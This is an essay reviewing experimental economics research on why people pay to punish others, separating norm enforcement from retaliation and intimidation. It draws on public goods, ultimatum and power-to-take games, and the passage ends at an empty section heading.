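# Why people punish to retaliate or intimidate, even at a cost to themselves

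## Costly punishment and what self-interest predicts

Costly punishment means accepting a loss in order to impose one on someone else. The punisher may give up money, spend effort or risk a fight, often with no prospect of recovering the loss. Economists, game theorists and evolutionary biologists study the behaviour largely through games that volunteers play for real money. Many of them have treated it as the way groups uphold shared rules. But people also punish to get even with someone who hurt them or to make others give way, and researchers disagree about how much of the punishment they observe comes from each motive.

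*The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000) describes an experiment with 78 people, nearly all undergraduates, at the University of Amsterdam. Participants spent half an hour at a computer task that earned most of them 15 guilders, about $7.50. The experimenters then paired them at random. One member of each pair, the taker, chose what share of the other's earnings to take. The victim could not prevent this or touch the taker's earnings, and could only destroy some or all of their own money before the taker got a share of it. Each pair played once, and the experimenters could not see what anyone had decided.

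The most common demand was 70 percent. A victim with 15 guilders who accepted it kept 4.50, and the taker got 10.50. A victim who destroyed everything kept nothing and left the taker nothing to take. Eight of the 39 victims destroyed income, six of them all of it and one 99 percent of it. All eight had faced a demand of 70 percent or more. Most victims accepted what was left to them, including 11 of the 19 who faced demands that high. One of the eight lost nothing by destroying income, because the taker had demanded everything, but the other seven gave up money they could have kept. Their choice is puzzling because they could not hope to get better treatment from the taker in a later round, as there wasn't one.

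### What a punisher responds to, and what the punishment is for

Nobody can tell from the act alone why those seven people did it. They may have thought people should not take what others have earned, or they may simply have wanted to hurt the person who hurt them.

Norm enforcement, retaliation and intimidation have different aims, which a petrol queue can illustrate. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, recall the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers queued for hours at petrol stations and some pushed in. Fistfights followed, and someone shot one queue-jumper dead. Suppose a car pushes into the middle of such a queue, and a driver near the front, who loses nothing by it, gets out and blocks the intruder's way. This is norm enforcement, which responds to the breach of a shared rule, whoever was harmed, and aims to have the rule kept.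 If the driver just behind the intruder hits him because of the ten minutes' delay, this is retaliation, or revenge. It responds to an injury to oneself, whether or not a rule was broken, and aims to harm the person who caused it. A man who threatens anyone who might reach the pump before him, including people whose turn it is, is using intimidation. It aims to make the target or onlookers yield and needs no earlier offence.

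Deterrence, or making a future act less likely by attaching a penalty to it, can belong to more than one of these categories. A driver who deters queue-jumping in general protects the whole queue, but if he only deters people from cutting in front of him, he protects himself and may leave the others no better off.

A single blow can serve all of these purposes at once. If the driver behind the intruder hits him in full view of the queue, he retaliates for an injury, punishes a breach of the rules and shows a crowd of strangers what happens to people who cross him. These purposes overlap because breaking a cooperative rule usually injures somebody, the injured person usually has the most reason to act, and the blow hurts the same person whatever the motive. Feuds are ambiguous in the same way. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, cites Italian vendettas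 and the revived blood feuds of Albania, in which a family that kills for honour avenges a loss, warns its neighbours and may also be obeying a local rule. To find out what punishment is for, researchers therefore have to change the circumstances one at a time. They let an unharmed bystander punish, hide the punisher's identity, rule out later meetings, or watch whether people punish someone who broke no rule.

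Biologists often work with a narrower concept. The zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker proposed a definition in 1995 that Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, break into three parts. One individual cheats by acting in a way that gives a partner a lower payoff than an alternative action would have. The harmed partner accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff. The cheat then cooperates more with the punisher, who ends up better off. Chancellor and Isbell (2008) define punishment more briefly as a tactic that raises the punisher's fitness in the long run by dissuading the target from repeating an action. Their definition doesn't mention cheating, so it also covers a dominant animal that drives a subordinate off food.

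Either way, an act counts as punishment under this definition only if it succeeds. The Amsterdam victims did not punish in this sense, because nothing the taker did later could repay them, and neither did the unharmed driver at the front of the queue. The definition is reasonable for a biologist looking for a strategy that natural selection could favour, but awkward for anyone studying whether punishment works, because it excludes punishment that fails. The broader definition, accepting a cost in order to impose one on another person, leaves the effects open. Raihani and Bshary still have good reason to require a cost, because spending resources purely to do harm is harder to explain than withholding help from a cheat, which saves the punisher something.

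### The public goods game

Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game, in which contributing helps everyone but keeping one's money pays the individual more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical version. Four anonymous players receive 20 tokens each, which are worth real money at the end. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes c tokens therefore earns

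20 − c + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6 whatever the others do, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But each player earns even more by keeping their own tokens while the others contribute.

The experimenters then add a second stage, in which players see what each of the others contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Herrmann and colleagues' version, each token spent removed three from the target, a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3, and players did not learn who had punished them. Nikiforakis added a third stage, in which punished players learned who had punished them and could retaliate. Combining his third stage with the 1:3 ratio gives a simple example of how a quarrel proceeds.

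Three players each contribute 20 tokens to the project, and the fourth, a free rider, contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The contributors have 24 each, and the free rider, who kept the original 20, has 44. One contributor spends 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider. The free rider retaliates by spending 3 to take 9 from the punisher.

| | Punisher | Each of the other two contributors | Free rider | Whole group |
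|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the contributions | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| After the punishment | 19 | 24 | 29 | 96 |
| After the counter-punishment | 10 | 24 | 26 | 84 |

The punisher ends with half of what they would have had if nobody had contributed. The group has 84 tokens, only four more than if everyone had kept everything. The two contributors who did not punish end with more than the one who did. *Why Punish?* (Carpenter, Matthews and Ong'ong'a, 2004) calls this a second-order social dilemma. If punishment makes the free rider contribute, everyone shares the benefit but only the punisher pays, so each contributor would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

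The payoffs in the table also make it hard to infer motives from behaviour. At a ratio of 1:3, every token spent narrows the gap between punisher and target by two. The contributor's 5 tokens cut the free rider's lead from 20 to 10, and 10 tokens would have eliminated it, leaving both with 14. So someone who hates being behind can make the same choice as someone who wants the free rider to contribute next time.

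The price of punishment differs between experiments, which matters when comparing them. In Fehr and Gächter's early experiments, each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings. A first point cost 1 token and would have taken 4.4 from the free rider in the table but only 2.4 from a contributor. Raihani and Bshary note that under such a rule, a given amount of harm costs less to inflict on free riders than on cooperators, which may be part of why people punish free riders.

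### Why self-interested players should never punish

The self-interested benchmark predicts what players would do if they cared only about their own material payoff and reasoned correctly. Fehr and Gächter describe correct reasoning as the ability to reason backwards from the end of the game, and they add that the players must all know this about one another. In this method, called backward induction, an analyst starts with the last decision in the game, works out what a self-interested player would do there, and takes that choice as known when analyzing the decision before it.

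If the example above is played only once, the last decision is the free rider's choice whether to strike back. Striking back costs 3 tokens and returns nothing, so a self-interested free rider does not do it. The contributor therefore has no reprisal to fear, but punishing still costs 5 tokens and returns nothing because the game is about to end, so the contributor does not punish. All four players can foresee this at the first stage. With no punishment to fear, they have no reason to accept the loss of 0.6 on every token they contribute, so nobody contributes. Everyone ends with 20 tokens, as they would without a punishment stage.

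The threat of punishment can sustain full contribution if players believe it. If the free rider expected one contributor to spend 5 tokens on punishing, free riding would earn 44 − 15 = 29 tokens, against 32 for contributing like the others. The free rider would therefore contribute, nobody would have to pay for punishment, and each of the other three would be 8 tokens better off. A lone punisher could still keep their own tokens, because nobody would punish them. But if two of the four plan to contribute everything and spend 5 tokens punishing anyone who gives less, each deters the other from free riding. Full contribution by all four is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own plan. However, the punishers would not want to carry out their threat, because once someone has free ridden, punishing would reduce a punisher's earnings from 24 tokens to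 19. Carpenter and colleagues call such threats incredible. Game theorists exclude equilibria that depend on them by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must still be their best one at every point the game could reach, even points reached only if someone misbehaves. The only subgame-perfect outcome is that everyone free rides and nobody punishes.

If others believed that a person was certain to punish, that person would benefit from the belief and rarely have to carry out a threat. A calculating person cannot easily inspire this belief, because everyone can work out that such a person will back down.

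Self-interested players will not fine each other even if they repeat the game a known number of times. Suppose the same four people know they will play ten rounds. In round 1, the contributor might see the 5 tokens spent on a fine as an investment. If the free rider then gives 20 tokens in every later round, the contributor gains 8 tokens each time, or 72 in all. But a fine changes a self-interested free rider's behaviour only if it makes another fine more likely. Round 10 is equivalent to a game played once, so nobody will impose a fine in it, whatever happened before. A fine in round 9 therefore cannot affect round 10, so nobody will impose one then either. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Klumpp makes the general point that if giving nothing is a strictly dominant choice in a single round, nobody should give in the subgame-perfect equilibrium of any finite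 number of rounds. Cooperation can survive for a while in some other finite games. Bayer (2019) cites a 1985 result by Benoit and Krishna, who showed that players can support cooperation by threatening to move from a better one-round equilibrium to a worse one. The public goods game with punishment has only one subgame-perfect outcome per round, so players cannot make that threat.

But this reasoning holds only if everyone knows that everyone else is self-interested. A small doubt about that can give even a selfish player a reason to build a reputation for retaliating.

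The prediction changes more when the game has no known end, because there is no last round to reason back from. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another, that one punishment would make the free rider contribute fully for as long as the game lasts, and that otherwise the free rider would never contribute. The expected number of further rounds is w/(1 − w), and in each the free rider's contribution is worth 8 tokens to the punisher. Spending 5 tokens on punishment therefore pays if 8w/(1 − w) is more than 5, or w is above about 0.38. If the free rider hits back once before giving in, as in the table, the quarrel costs the punisher 14 tokens and w has to exceed about 0.64. Under these conditions punishment is a profitable investment, even though the other two contributors get the same benefit without spending anything. Each of the three would still prefer that one of the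 others did the punishing.

Experiments broadly support the argument about games with an uncertain end, at least for cooperation. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reviews games in which two players choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. It reports that people cooperate more when the game is repeated, and more still as the chance of another round rises. But the theory allows many outcomes, because patient players can use threats to sustain full contribution, no contribution, or many arrangements in between. Raihani and Bshary point to theoretical work in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group, which would include paying tribute to a bully.

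To test whether people punish against their material interest, experimenters try to rule out any future benefit to the punisher. Fehr and Gächter announced the number of rounds in advance, reshuffled the groups after each round in some sessions, and in one version made sure that no two people ever met twice. Their players still punished free riders.

### Three meanings of "irrational"

Such results show that the benchmark wrongly predicts what many people do. It is based on the assumptions that people care only about money and that they reason correctly, but the results do not show which assumption to give up. Commentators who call costly punishment irrational tend to conflate three different criticisms.

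One charge against costly punishment is that the punisher loses money. This is true by construction in a one-shot game, and it was plainly true of the Amsterdam victim who destroyed 4.50 guilders.

Another charge is that the punisher acts inconsistently with their own preferences. Giving up money doesn't by itself show this, because rational choice theory doesn't require people to want only money. If the victim accepts, they leave with 4.50 guilders of their earnings and the taker leaves with 25.50. If they destroy everything, they leave with nothing and the taker leaves with 15. A victim can prefer the second result, in which case destroying the money is consistent with their preferences. The charge holds only if their choices contradict one another, or if they do in anger what they would not choose on reflection.

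The Amsterdam experiment cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of anger. Nobody destroyed anything when the demand was below 70 percent. Taking a guilder from the taker cost the victim 2.33 guilders at a demand of 30 percent and only 0.43 at 70 percent, so victims may have been behaving like ordinary consumers, who buy less of something when it costs more. But a higher demand is also a worse provocation. Bosman and van Winden emphasize that victims nearly always destroyed everything or nothing. To them this suggests that the stronger of two motives took over, because a person who weighed revenge against money would usually settle somewhere in the middle. They found that irritation and contempt drove the destruction, and they cite psychological work according to which an emotion can become too strong for a person to regulate. That reading is plausible, but the pattern does not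 require it. Within each pair, the price of harm was the same for the first guilder as for the last, so someone who put a steady value on each guilder the taker lost would also destroy everything or nothing.

The remaining claim is that punishers lose evolutionary fitness, or lifetime reproductive success. Laboratory experiments cannot settle this because, as Raihani and Bshary stress, what a person gains or loses by acting on a punitive urge in a game does not capture the urge's fitness consequences. Selection acts on a disposition across all the situations in which it operates, so a disposition that leads to a loss in one encounter can still increase fitness over a lifetime.

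Carpenter and colleagues give a simple model of how this might happen. In their two-player version of the contribution game, each type of player becomes more common when it earns more than the average and rarer when it earns less. A punisher who meets a free rider earns 27.5, while a contributor who doesn't punish earns 37.5, so punishing always lowers the punisher's earnings. In a population of free riders, punishers die out. But if punishers are common enough at the start, free riders earn so little that they disappear first. With nobody left to punish, being willing to punish no longer lowers earnings, so it can persist. This remains stable as long as at least 62.5 percent of the population would punish. The model treats game payoffs as fitness and leaves out free riders who retaliate, so it shows only that this is possible.

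Retaliation can therefore lose a person money but still follow from consistent preferences and increase their evolutionary fitness. Someone who calmly and knowingly ruins themselves for revenge can also be acting on consistent preferences, even though the revenge reduces their fitness.

*Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences* distinguishes proximate explanations, of how a behaviour works, from ultimate explanations, of why it exists. Questions about preferences call for the first kind, and questions about fitness call for the second. For the Amsterdam victims, the proximate explanation is irritation and contempt at a greedy demand. An ultimate explanation would be the reason natural selection favoured people who have such feelings when somebody takes what is theirs. Perhaps their ancestors' anger deterred others from robbing them. If so,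 the anger and the deterrence are parts of the same explanation. People can be angry without thinking about deterrence, just as they can be hungry without thinking about nutrition, so evidence that punishers are angry is not evidence against this explanation.

The word "aim" is ambiguous in the same way. A driver who only wants to hurt the man who cut in front of him is retaliating, judged by his motives. But the disposition he acts on may have spread because it made other people yield, or because it kept groups in order. So the answer to whether punishment serves norms, revenge or intimidation may depend on whether we are asking what punishers want or what effects that desire has had.

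## People punish cooperators and strike back at their punishers

Fehr and Gächter's players mostly punished free riders, and so did players in most experiments that other economists ran in the United States and Western Europe over the next few years. When Herrmann and colleagues ran the public goods game in 16 cities, they found that those regions were the exception. In many other places people also punished cooperators, sometimes as harshly as free riders.

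### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social background, most of whom did not know each other. They played in fixed groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. The researchers call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

People punished free riders in every city. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had given up to ten tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens when the gap was larger. The differences between cities in how heavily people punished free riders had only weak statistical significance. The cities differed much more clearly in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more. Muscat had the most, followed by Athens, Riyadh, Samara, Minsk and Istanbul. Boston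 had the least, followed by Melbourne, Nottingham and St. Gallen.

These differences went with large differences in cooperation. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
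| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When participants could punish, contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. Students in Melbourne contributed the least when they could not punish, but nearly tripled their contributions when they could. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

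Antisocial punishment may not have caused all of this. In the cities that later had the most of it, players had already contributed less in the first period, before anyone had been punished. But among groups in the same city that started at the same level, an extra point of antisocial punishment, averaged over the group, still went with about 1.3 tokens less in later contributions, while an extra point of punishment for free riding went with about half a token more. Antisocial punishment could plausibly lower contributions because giving more is a poor way to escape punishment if people punish the generous as well. In 15 of the 16 cities, low contributors gave more after others punished them, but they responded much less where antisocial punishment was common.

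Herrmann and colleagues then compared punishment in the cities with two measures of their societies. They measured civic norms by how strongly citizens condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They measured the rule of law with an index that includes the quality of courts and police. Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms were weak and where the rule of law was weak. Free riders were punished more harshly where civic norms were strong, but the rule of law made no clear difference to their punishment. These are correlations across a small number of countries, and wealth, politics and history vary along with both measures. Raihani and Bshary cite a compatible result from a meta-analysis of 18 societies, in which the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer ones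 with less trust.

### Is antisocial punishment revenge?

Free riders have an obvious grievance against cooperators, who are the most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues checked whether players spent more on antisocial punishment after being punished in the previous period. Across all the cities combined, they clearly did, even after the researchers controlled for what both the punisher and the target had contributed. Individually, seven cities showed a strong effect, two showed a weak one, and seven showed no reliable effect.

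But revenge is an inference here, because players didn't know who had punished them. Those who wanted to get even had to guess, and the best guess was someone who had contributed a lot. The same pattern could arise if people who had just lost money took out their frustration on anyone they could punish.

Herrmann and colleagues mention several other possible motives. A player who gave 10 tokens may punish someone who gave 12 simply to get everyone to give 20, which counts as antisocial punishment under the study's definition. In most cities, the more a target had given, the less antisocial punishment they received, which fits that explanation. People may also resent do-gooders who make them look bad, dislike anyone who departs from the group's behavior, or distrust strangers. Some may be competing for status or trying to earn more than the others.

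An experiment in Bonn separates revenge from these motives more clearly. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *Cooperation Norms in Multiple-Stage Punishment*, formed new groups of four in every round and let players punish in several stages within the round. Players could see who had punished them. In the first stage, when there was nothing to avenge, the highest contributor in a group punished the lowest in 32 percent of possible cases, and the lowest contributors punished almost nobody. In the second stage, the lowest contributors began to punish, in about 5 percent of possible cases. Nicklisch and Wolff conclude that low contributors who punished high contributors were mostly retaliating for an earlier punishment. They suggest that antisocial punishment in earlier experiments was either revenge against players guessed to have punished before or a pre-emptive strike against likely punishers.

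One result from a second version of the game does not fit. Bystanders in this version could publicly approve or disapprove of each planned punishment, and the lowest contributors punished others in about 4 percent of cases from the very first stage. Nicklisch and Wolff could not explain the difference. Bonn was also in the lower half of Herrmann and colleagues' ranking for antisocial punishment, so its students may tell us little about why people in Muscat or Athens punish cooperators. *The cost of noise* reports that players who contribute less punish antisocially more, which we would expect whether free riders are taking revenge or trying to stay ahead.

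### What retaliation does to cooperation

Researchers can observe revenge directly when players know who punished them, as in Nikiforakis's three-stage game with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Some groups kept the same members for all ten periods, while the experimenter reshuffled the others each period. Each period ended after the retaliation stage, so no feud could develop within it.

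Players retaliated for a minority of punishments: 25 percent of 136 in the reshuffled groups and 30 percent of 91 in the fixed groups. When players in the fixed groups retaliated, they punished more heavily than the original punisher had in 41 percent of cases and equally heavily in 44 percent.

Even so, the possibility of retaliation changed how everyone behaved. Players punished significantly less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, although there was more free riding to punish. Contributions in the fixed groups averaged 8.4 tokens, against 14.8 in a comparison session where nobody could retaliate, and more than half of the players gave nothing in the last period. Punishment was also much less effective at raising contributions. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, 78 percent of players in reshuffled groups and 89 percent in fixed groups contributed more after being punished.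 Only about 30 percent did so here, and even people who did not strike back were reluctant to give more. One player bought 77 punishment points over the ten periods without getting the rest of the group to cooperate, and eventually cut his own contribution too.

The groups usually earned less than they had in the same game without punishment. This happened in nine of the ten periods when the experimenter reshuffled them and in six of the ten when he did not. Nikiforakis (2008) also concludes in the published version of this work, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders, cooperation breaks down, and groups earn less than they would if nobody could punish. However, ten periods may be too few for punishment to repay its cost.

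Players who get a second chance to punish can retaliate, but they can also penalise someone for failing to punish a free rider, which should strengthen cooperation. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated the two effects by controlling what information players received. In the experiment, 120 students in Rennes played 20 periods in fixed groups of four, in one of five versions of the game.

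| Version of the game | What players learned before they could punish again | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One punishment stage | There was no second chance | 15.5 |
| Two stages, "No Revenge" | Who had punished the others, but not who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Two stages, "Full Information" | Who had punished whom | 10.6 |
| Two stages, "Revenge Only" | Only who had punished them | 7.2 |
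| Five stages | Who had punished whom, after every stage | 9.9 |

When players learned only who had punished them, contributions were less than half of what they were with a single punishment stage. Average earnings in this version were 19.94 tokens, almost exactly what everyone would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Players assigned fewer punishment points over two stages than players in the single-stage version did in one, and those who suffered retaliation punished less in the next period. Players who could see how others punished penalised people for being too lenient, but this did not raise contributions significantly. Each version had only six groups, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the drop caused by retaliation is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

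The "No Revenge" version also supports the idea that Herrmann and colleagues' players were taking revenge on people they guessed had punished them. Players in Rennes who did not know who had punished them could still see who was punishing other people heavily. The more someone had punished others, the more punishment that person received from players who had just lost money. Denant-Boemont and colleagues call this blind vengeance.

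Cooperation does not always collapse when people can retaliate. In Nicklisch and Wolff's experiment, players still contributed half of their tokens in the final round, and by then earned about 24.5 tokens per round, compared with the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed. But Raihani and Bshary point out that most studies in which punishment increased cooperation had prevented the targets from retaliating, by reshuffling the groups or by other means. The results of those studies may therefore not hold where retaliation is possible.

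### Vendettas in the laboratory

Some of the Rennes students got into feuds when there were five punishment stages. In one period, a player who had contributed 12 tokens assigned 5 punishment points to a player who had contributed nothing. The free rider replied with 1 point, the contributor answered with 3, the free rider with 2, and the contributor finished with another 2. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the contribution stage, so the free rider lost all of those earnings and the contributor lost three tenths, plus the cost of punishing.

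In this version players received an average of 4.1 points per period, compared with 1.5 with only one punishment stage. Average earnings were negative in the early periods and never reached 20 tokens. Players punished most heavily in the last stage, when nobody could strike back.

In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) traced how such quarrels begin. In their public goods game, 96 biology students could each contribute one euro or keep it, and then had five rounds in which to punish one another. Everyone could see who had punished whom. They played three times, each time in a new group. In the first round of punishment, contributors mainly punished people who had not contributed. From the second round on, the more a player had just spent on punishing someone, the more that person spent on punishing them back. Of the players who punished, 80 percent retaliated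 at some point in the first game, compared with 42 percent in the third. In each of the later games, about ten of the 96 players spent heavily on punishment in the last round, often to retaliate for a punishment from several rounds before.

Despite this, the share of students who contributed rose from 48 to 72 percent. They may have learned that free riding got them punished, although they were also learning that punishing others did too.

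Feuds are less common when people can avoid starting them. Fehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann in which punishment continued for as long as somebody kept punishing, and players could spend all their remaining money on a single attack. Punishment lasted long enough for a vendetta to be possible in only about 7 percent of groups, because players who feared one did not punish at all. A low rate of retaliation can therefore mean either that people are forgiving or that they are too afraid to give anyone a reason to retaliate.

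Fehl and colleagues also found that vendettas were scarce when 42 students played in pairs. They had expected this, since someone with only one partner can respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation, which costs less than punishing. But nearly 80 percent of the paired students cooperated from the start, so they had little reason to punish each other. Other studies have found retaliation in pairs. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* reports a two-round trust game in which 44 percent of those whose partner let them down paid to punish. The punished partners did not become more generous, and were more likely to punish in the next round. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) found that punishment sometimes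 made a partner more likely both to stop cooperating and to retaliate.

In all of these games, a feud could begin with an attempt to enforce cooperation. Two other experiments had no shared project and still produced hostility. In *Pointless vendettas* (2009), two groups of four met for ten rounds, and each player could pay to reduce the payoffs of people in the other group, though nobody gained money by doing so. Fear of retaliation kept the rate of destruction down to 13 percent, but it rose to 40 percent when the experimenters added a purely symbolic reward. In *Vendettas* (2014), Bolle, Tan and Zizzo gave two rivals each a chance of winning a prize and let them attack each other. In two thirds of cases the attacks led to the worst possible outcome, and people retaliated even when aggression brought them no immediate gain. Cooling-off periods reduced the aggression, which suggests that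 some of it came from emotions that fade.

### Anger, guilt and suspicion

Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, asked people how they felt during such an exchange. In their two-player game, the first player could give up 50 points, which the experimenters multiplied by six and passed to the second player. The second player could return 150 points, which split the gain equally, or 50 points, or nothing. The first player could then punish the second, who could retaliate, and so on until one of them stopped or ran out of points. Each point spent on punishment took four from the other player. Before each decision, the players rated their anger, guilt and other emotions on a seven-point scale. Of the 162 students, 136 played this version and the rest played without punishment.

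First players punished 68 percent of the second players who returned less than half of the gain. Of those punished, 40 percent retaliated, even though they had behaved selfishly. Many were not retaliating to catch up. Thirteen of the punished players had at least as many points as their punisher, and seven of them still retaliated. More than half of the first players who could then punish again did so.

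First players punished out of anger, and this made second players angry in turn. The angry second players who felt little guilt all retaliated, while those who also felt guilty never did. Only about 20 people faced this choice, so these groups were tiny, and Hopfensitz and Reuben observed guilt rather than inducing it. Second players felt guilty because they had returned too little, and punishment did not make them feel any guiltier. If the pattern is real, punishment seems to work best on people who already think they have done wrong, while others are more likely to see it as an attack that deserves retaliation. That could help explain the results from the 16 cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that their students may have differed in how ashamed they felt when others punished them for contributing little.

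Retaliation in this game raised the average cost of taking a point from the other player from 0.25 to 0.40 points, which was still low. First players kept cooperating and punishing with new partners, and second players returned more than twice as much as in the version without punishment. But the punishment used up the gains from the extra cooperation, so average earnings were no higher.

Researchers can also study people's motives by reading what they say to each other while deciding. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, ran a 15-period public goods game with 336 students at the University of York. Some played alone. Others played in teams of three, each acting as a single player, and had a minute to discuss each decision in an online chat. In half of the groups, players could punish and then counter-punish at a ratio of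 1:3. Two coders read the chats and marked which motives from a list of possible ones appeared in each.

Teams punished more in the first stage when their members complained that another team had contributed less than average, and when they expressed anger or enjoyment of punishing. The only motive that predicted counter-punishment was an emotional desire to hit back at a team that had punished them. Kamei and Tabero conclude that emotion alone drives counter-punishment, which slightly overstates their evidence. They analyzed only the motives on which their two coders agreed reasonably well, so they could have excluded a strategic motive that was hard to recognise. Since emotion also predicted the punishment of free riders, we cannot tell from a punisher's anger whether they are enforcing a norm or taking revenge.

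People who are punished may try to judge the punisher's motive. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared punishment by the victim of an offence with the same punishment by an unaffected third party. Offenders were 66.3 percent more likely to retaliate against the victim, and victims lost 64.6 percent more to retaliation than third parties did. In a survey, respondents thought a victim was much more likely than a third party to have an ulterior motive, such as a desire for revenge. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis conclude that this suspicion provokes people to strike back. However, their experiment varied who punished, not what offenders believed about the punisher, and offenders may have had other reasons to accept a penalty more readily from a third party.

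### How common retaliation is

Kamei and Tabero's figures allow a rough comparison between retaliation and the punishment of free riders. In the first punishment stage, players who had contributed less than their group's average lost 1.82 points each on average, about five times the 0.36 that everyone else lost. These averages imply that roughly four fifths of the first-stage losses fell on low contributors. In Nikiforakis's experiment, players retaliated against 25 to 30 percent of punishments, so retaliation made up about a fifth of all acts of punishment.

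British students playing this game punish low contributions several times as often as they take revenge on a punisher. The balance is different in cities like Muscat and Athens, and in games with more rounds of punishment, a larger share of punishments are responses to earlier ones. Antisocial punishment can also be common overall even when its rate per encounter is low. In more than two thirds of the pairings that Herrmann and colleagues analyzed, the potential target had contributed at least as much as the potential punisher, so there were far more opportunities for antisocial punishment than for punishing free riders.

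Retaliation also has more influence than its frequency suggests, because much of it is aimed at people who uphold cooperation. In York, players who had punished low contributors lost an average of 1.87 points to counter-punishment, and those who had punished others lost 2.63, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Retaliators evidently did not spare people who had punished them for a good reason. Since most first-stage punishment was aimed at low contributors, those who punished them probably suffered most of the retaliation. Neither contributions nor earnings were significantly higher in the groups that could punish than in those that could not.

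Some punishment of free riders may also be revenge rather than norm enforcement, because a free rider costs every other member of the group money.

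## The view that punishment expresses a preference for fairness and reciprocity

Behavioural economists explain both revenge and norm enforcement by arguing that people pay to punish because they want to. They keep the standard economic assumption that people maximise what they value, but add that many people value fair shares and repaying unkindness as well as their own money. A contributor who spends 5 tokens to fine a free rider therefore values the punishment more than the tokens. *Why social preferences matter* attributes such preferences to a substantial fraction of people and criticises economists for ignoring how these people differ from selfish ones.

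Behavioural economists drop the benchmark's assumption that people care only about money, but keep the assumption that people reason correctly. This lets them add a concern for fairness to each player's payoff and use ordinary game theory to predict who will punish and how much they will give up to do it.

### Punishment with nothing to gain

The case for this view starts from experiments in which people cannot profit from punishing. In Fehr and Gächter's "Stranger" sessions, a computer drew new groups of four from 24 Swiss students every round. A player's chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was about 1 in 1,800. The chance of meeting at least one of them again was about 36 percent, though nobody could recognise a former partner. But players contributed and punished similarly in other sessions, where no two people met twice.

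In the Stranger sessions, average contributions rose from 3.7 tokens without punishment to 11.5 with it. By the last round without punishment, 75 percent of the players gave nothing. Players received about one extra punishment point for every four tokens they gave below the others' average. Giving more than the average had no measurable effect on punishment. People kept punishing in the final round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone.

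The free riders they fined usually gave more in the next round, but a different group benefited. Elster (2005) explains that this is what Fehr means by "altruistic punishment": A pays to punish B, and B then treats C better. Elster calls the punishment altruistic "at least in its consequences". That qualification is important because C would benefit just as much if A wanted only revenge.

Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played how angry they would feel if they met a free rider who had given 2 francs to a project. When the respondents and the other two members had given 14 to 18 francs, the median rating was 6 on a seven-point scale. When those contributions were 3 to 7 francs, it was 4. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger from the generous contributors, with a median of 7. Potential free riders therefore have reason to believe that others will punish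 them, even though a calculating person would not. But these answers don't show whether people are angry about the broken norm or about their own loss.

The ultimatum game provides similar evidence with only two players. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer would offer almost nothing. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected results from several countries. Of 875 offers, 71 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and under 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia when the sum was worth three months of a participant's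 income.

A responder who rejects an offer of 20 percent of the money punishes the proposer at a personal cost, giving up one unit to take away four. Fehr and Gächter (1998) note that people also repay kind and hostile acts when the experimenter cannot see what any individual chose, so they are not merely trying to impress the researchers.

### The price of being behind

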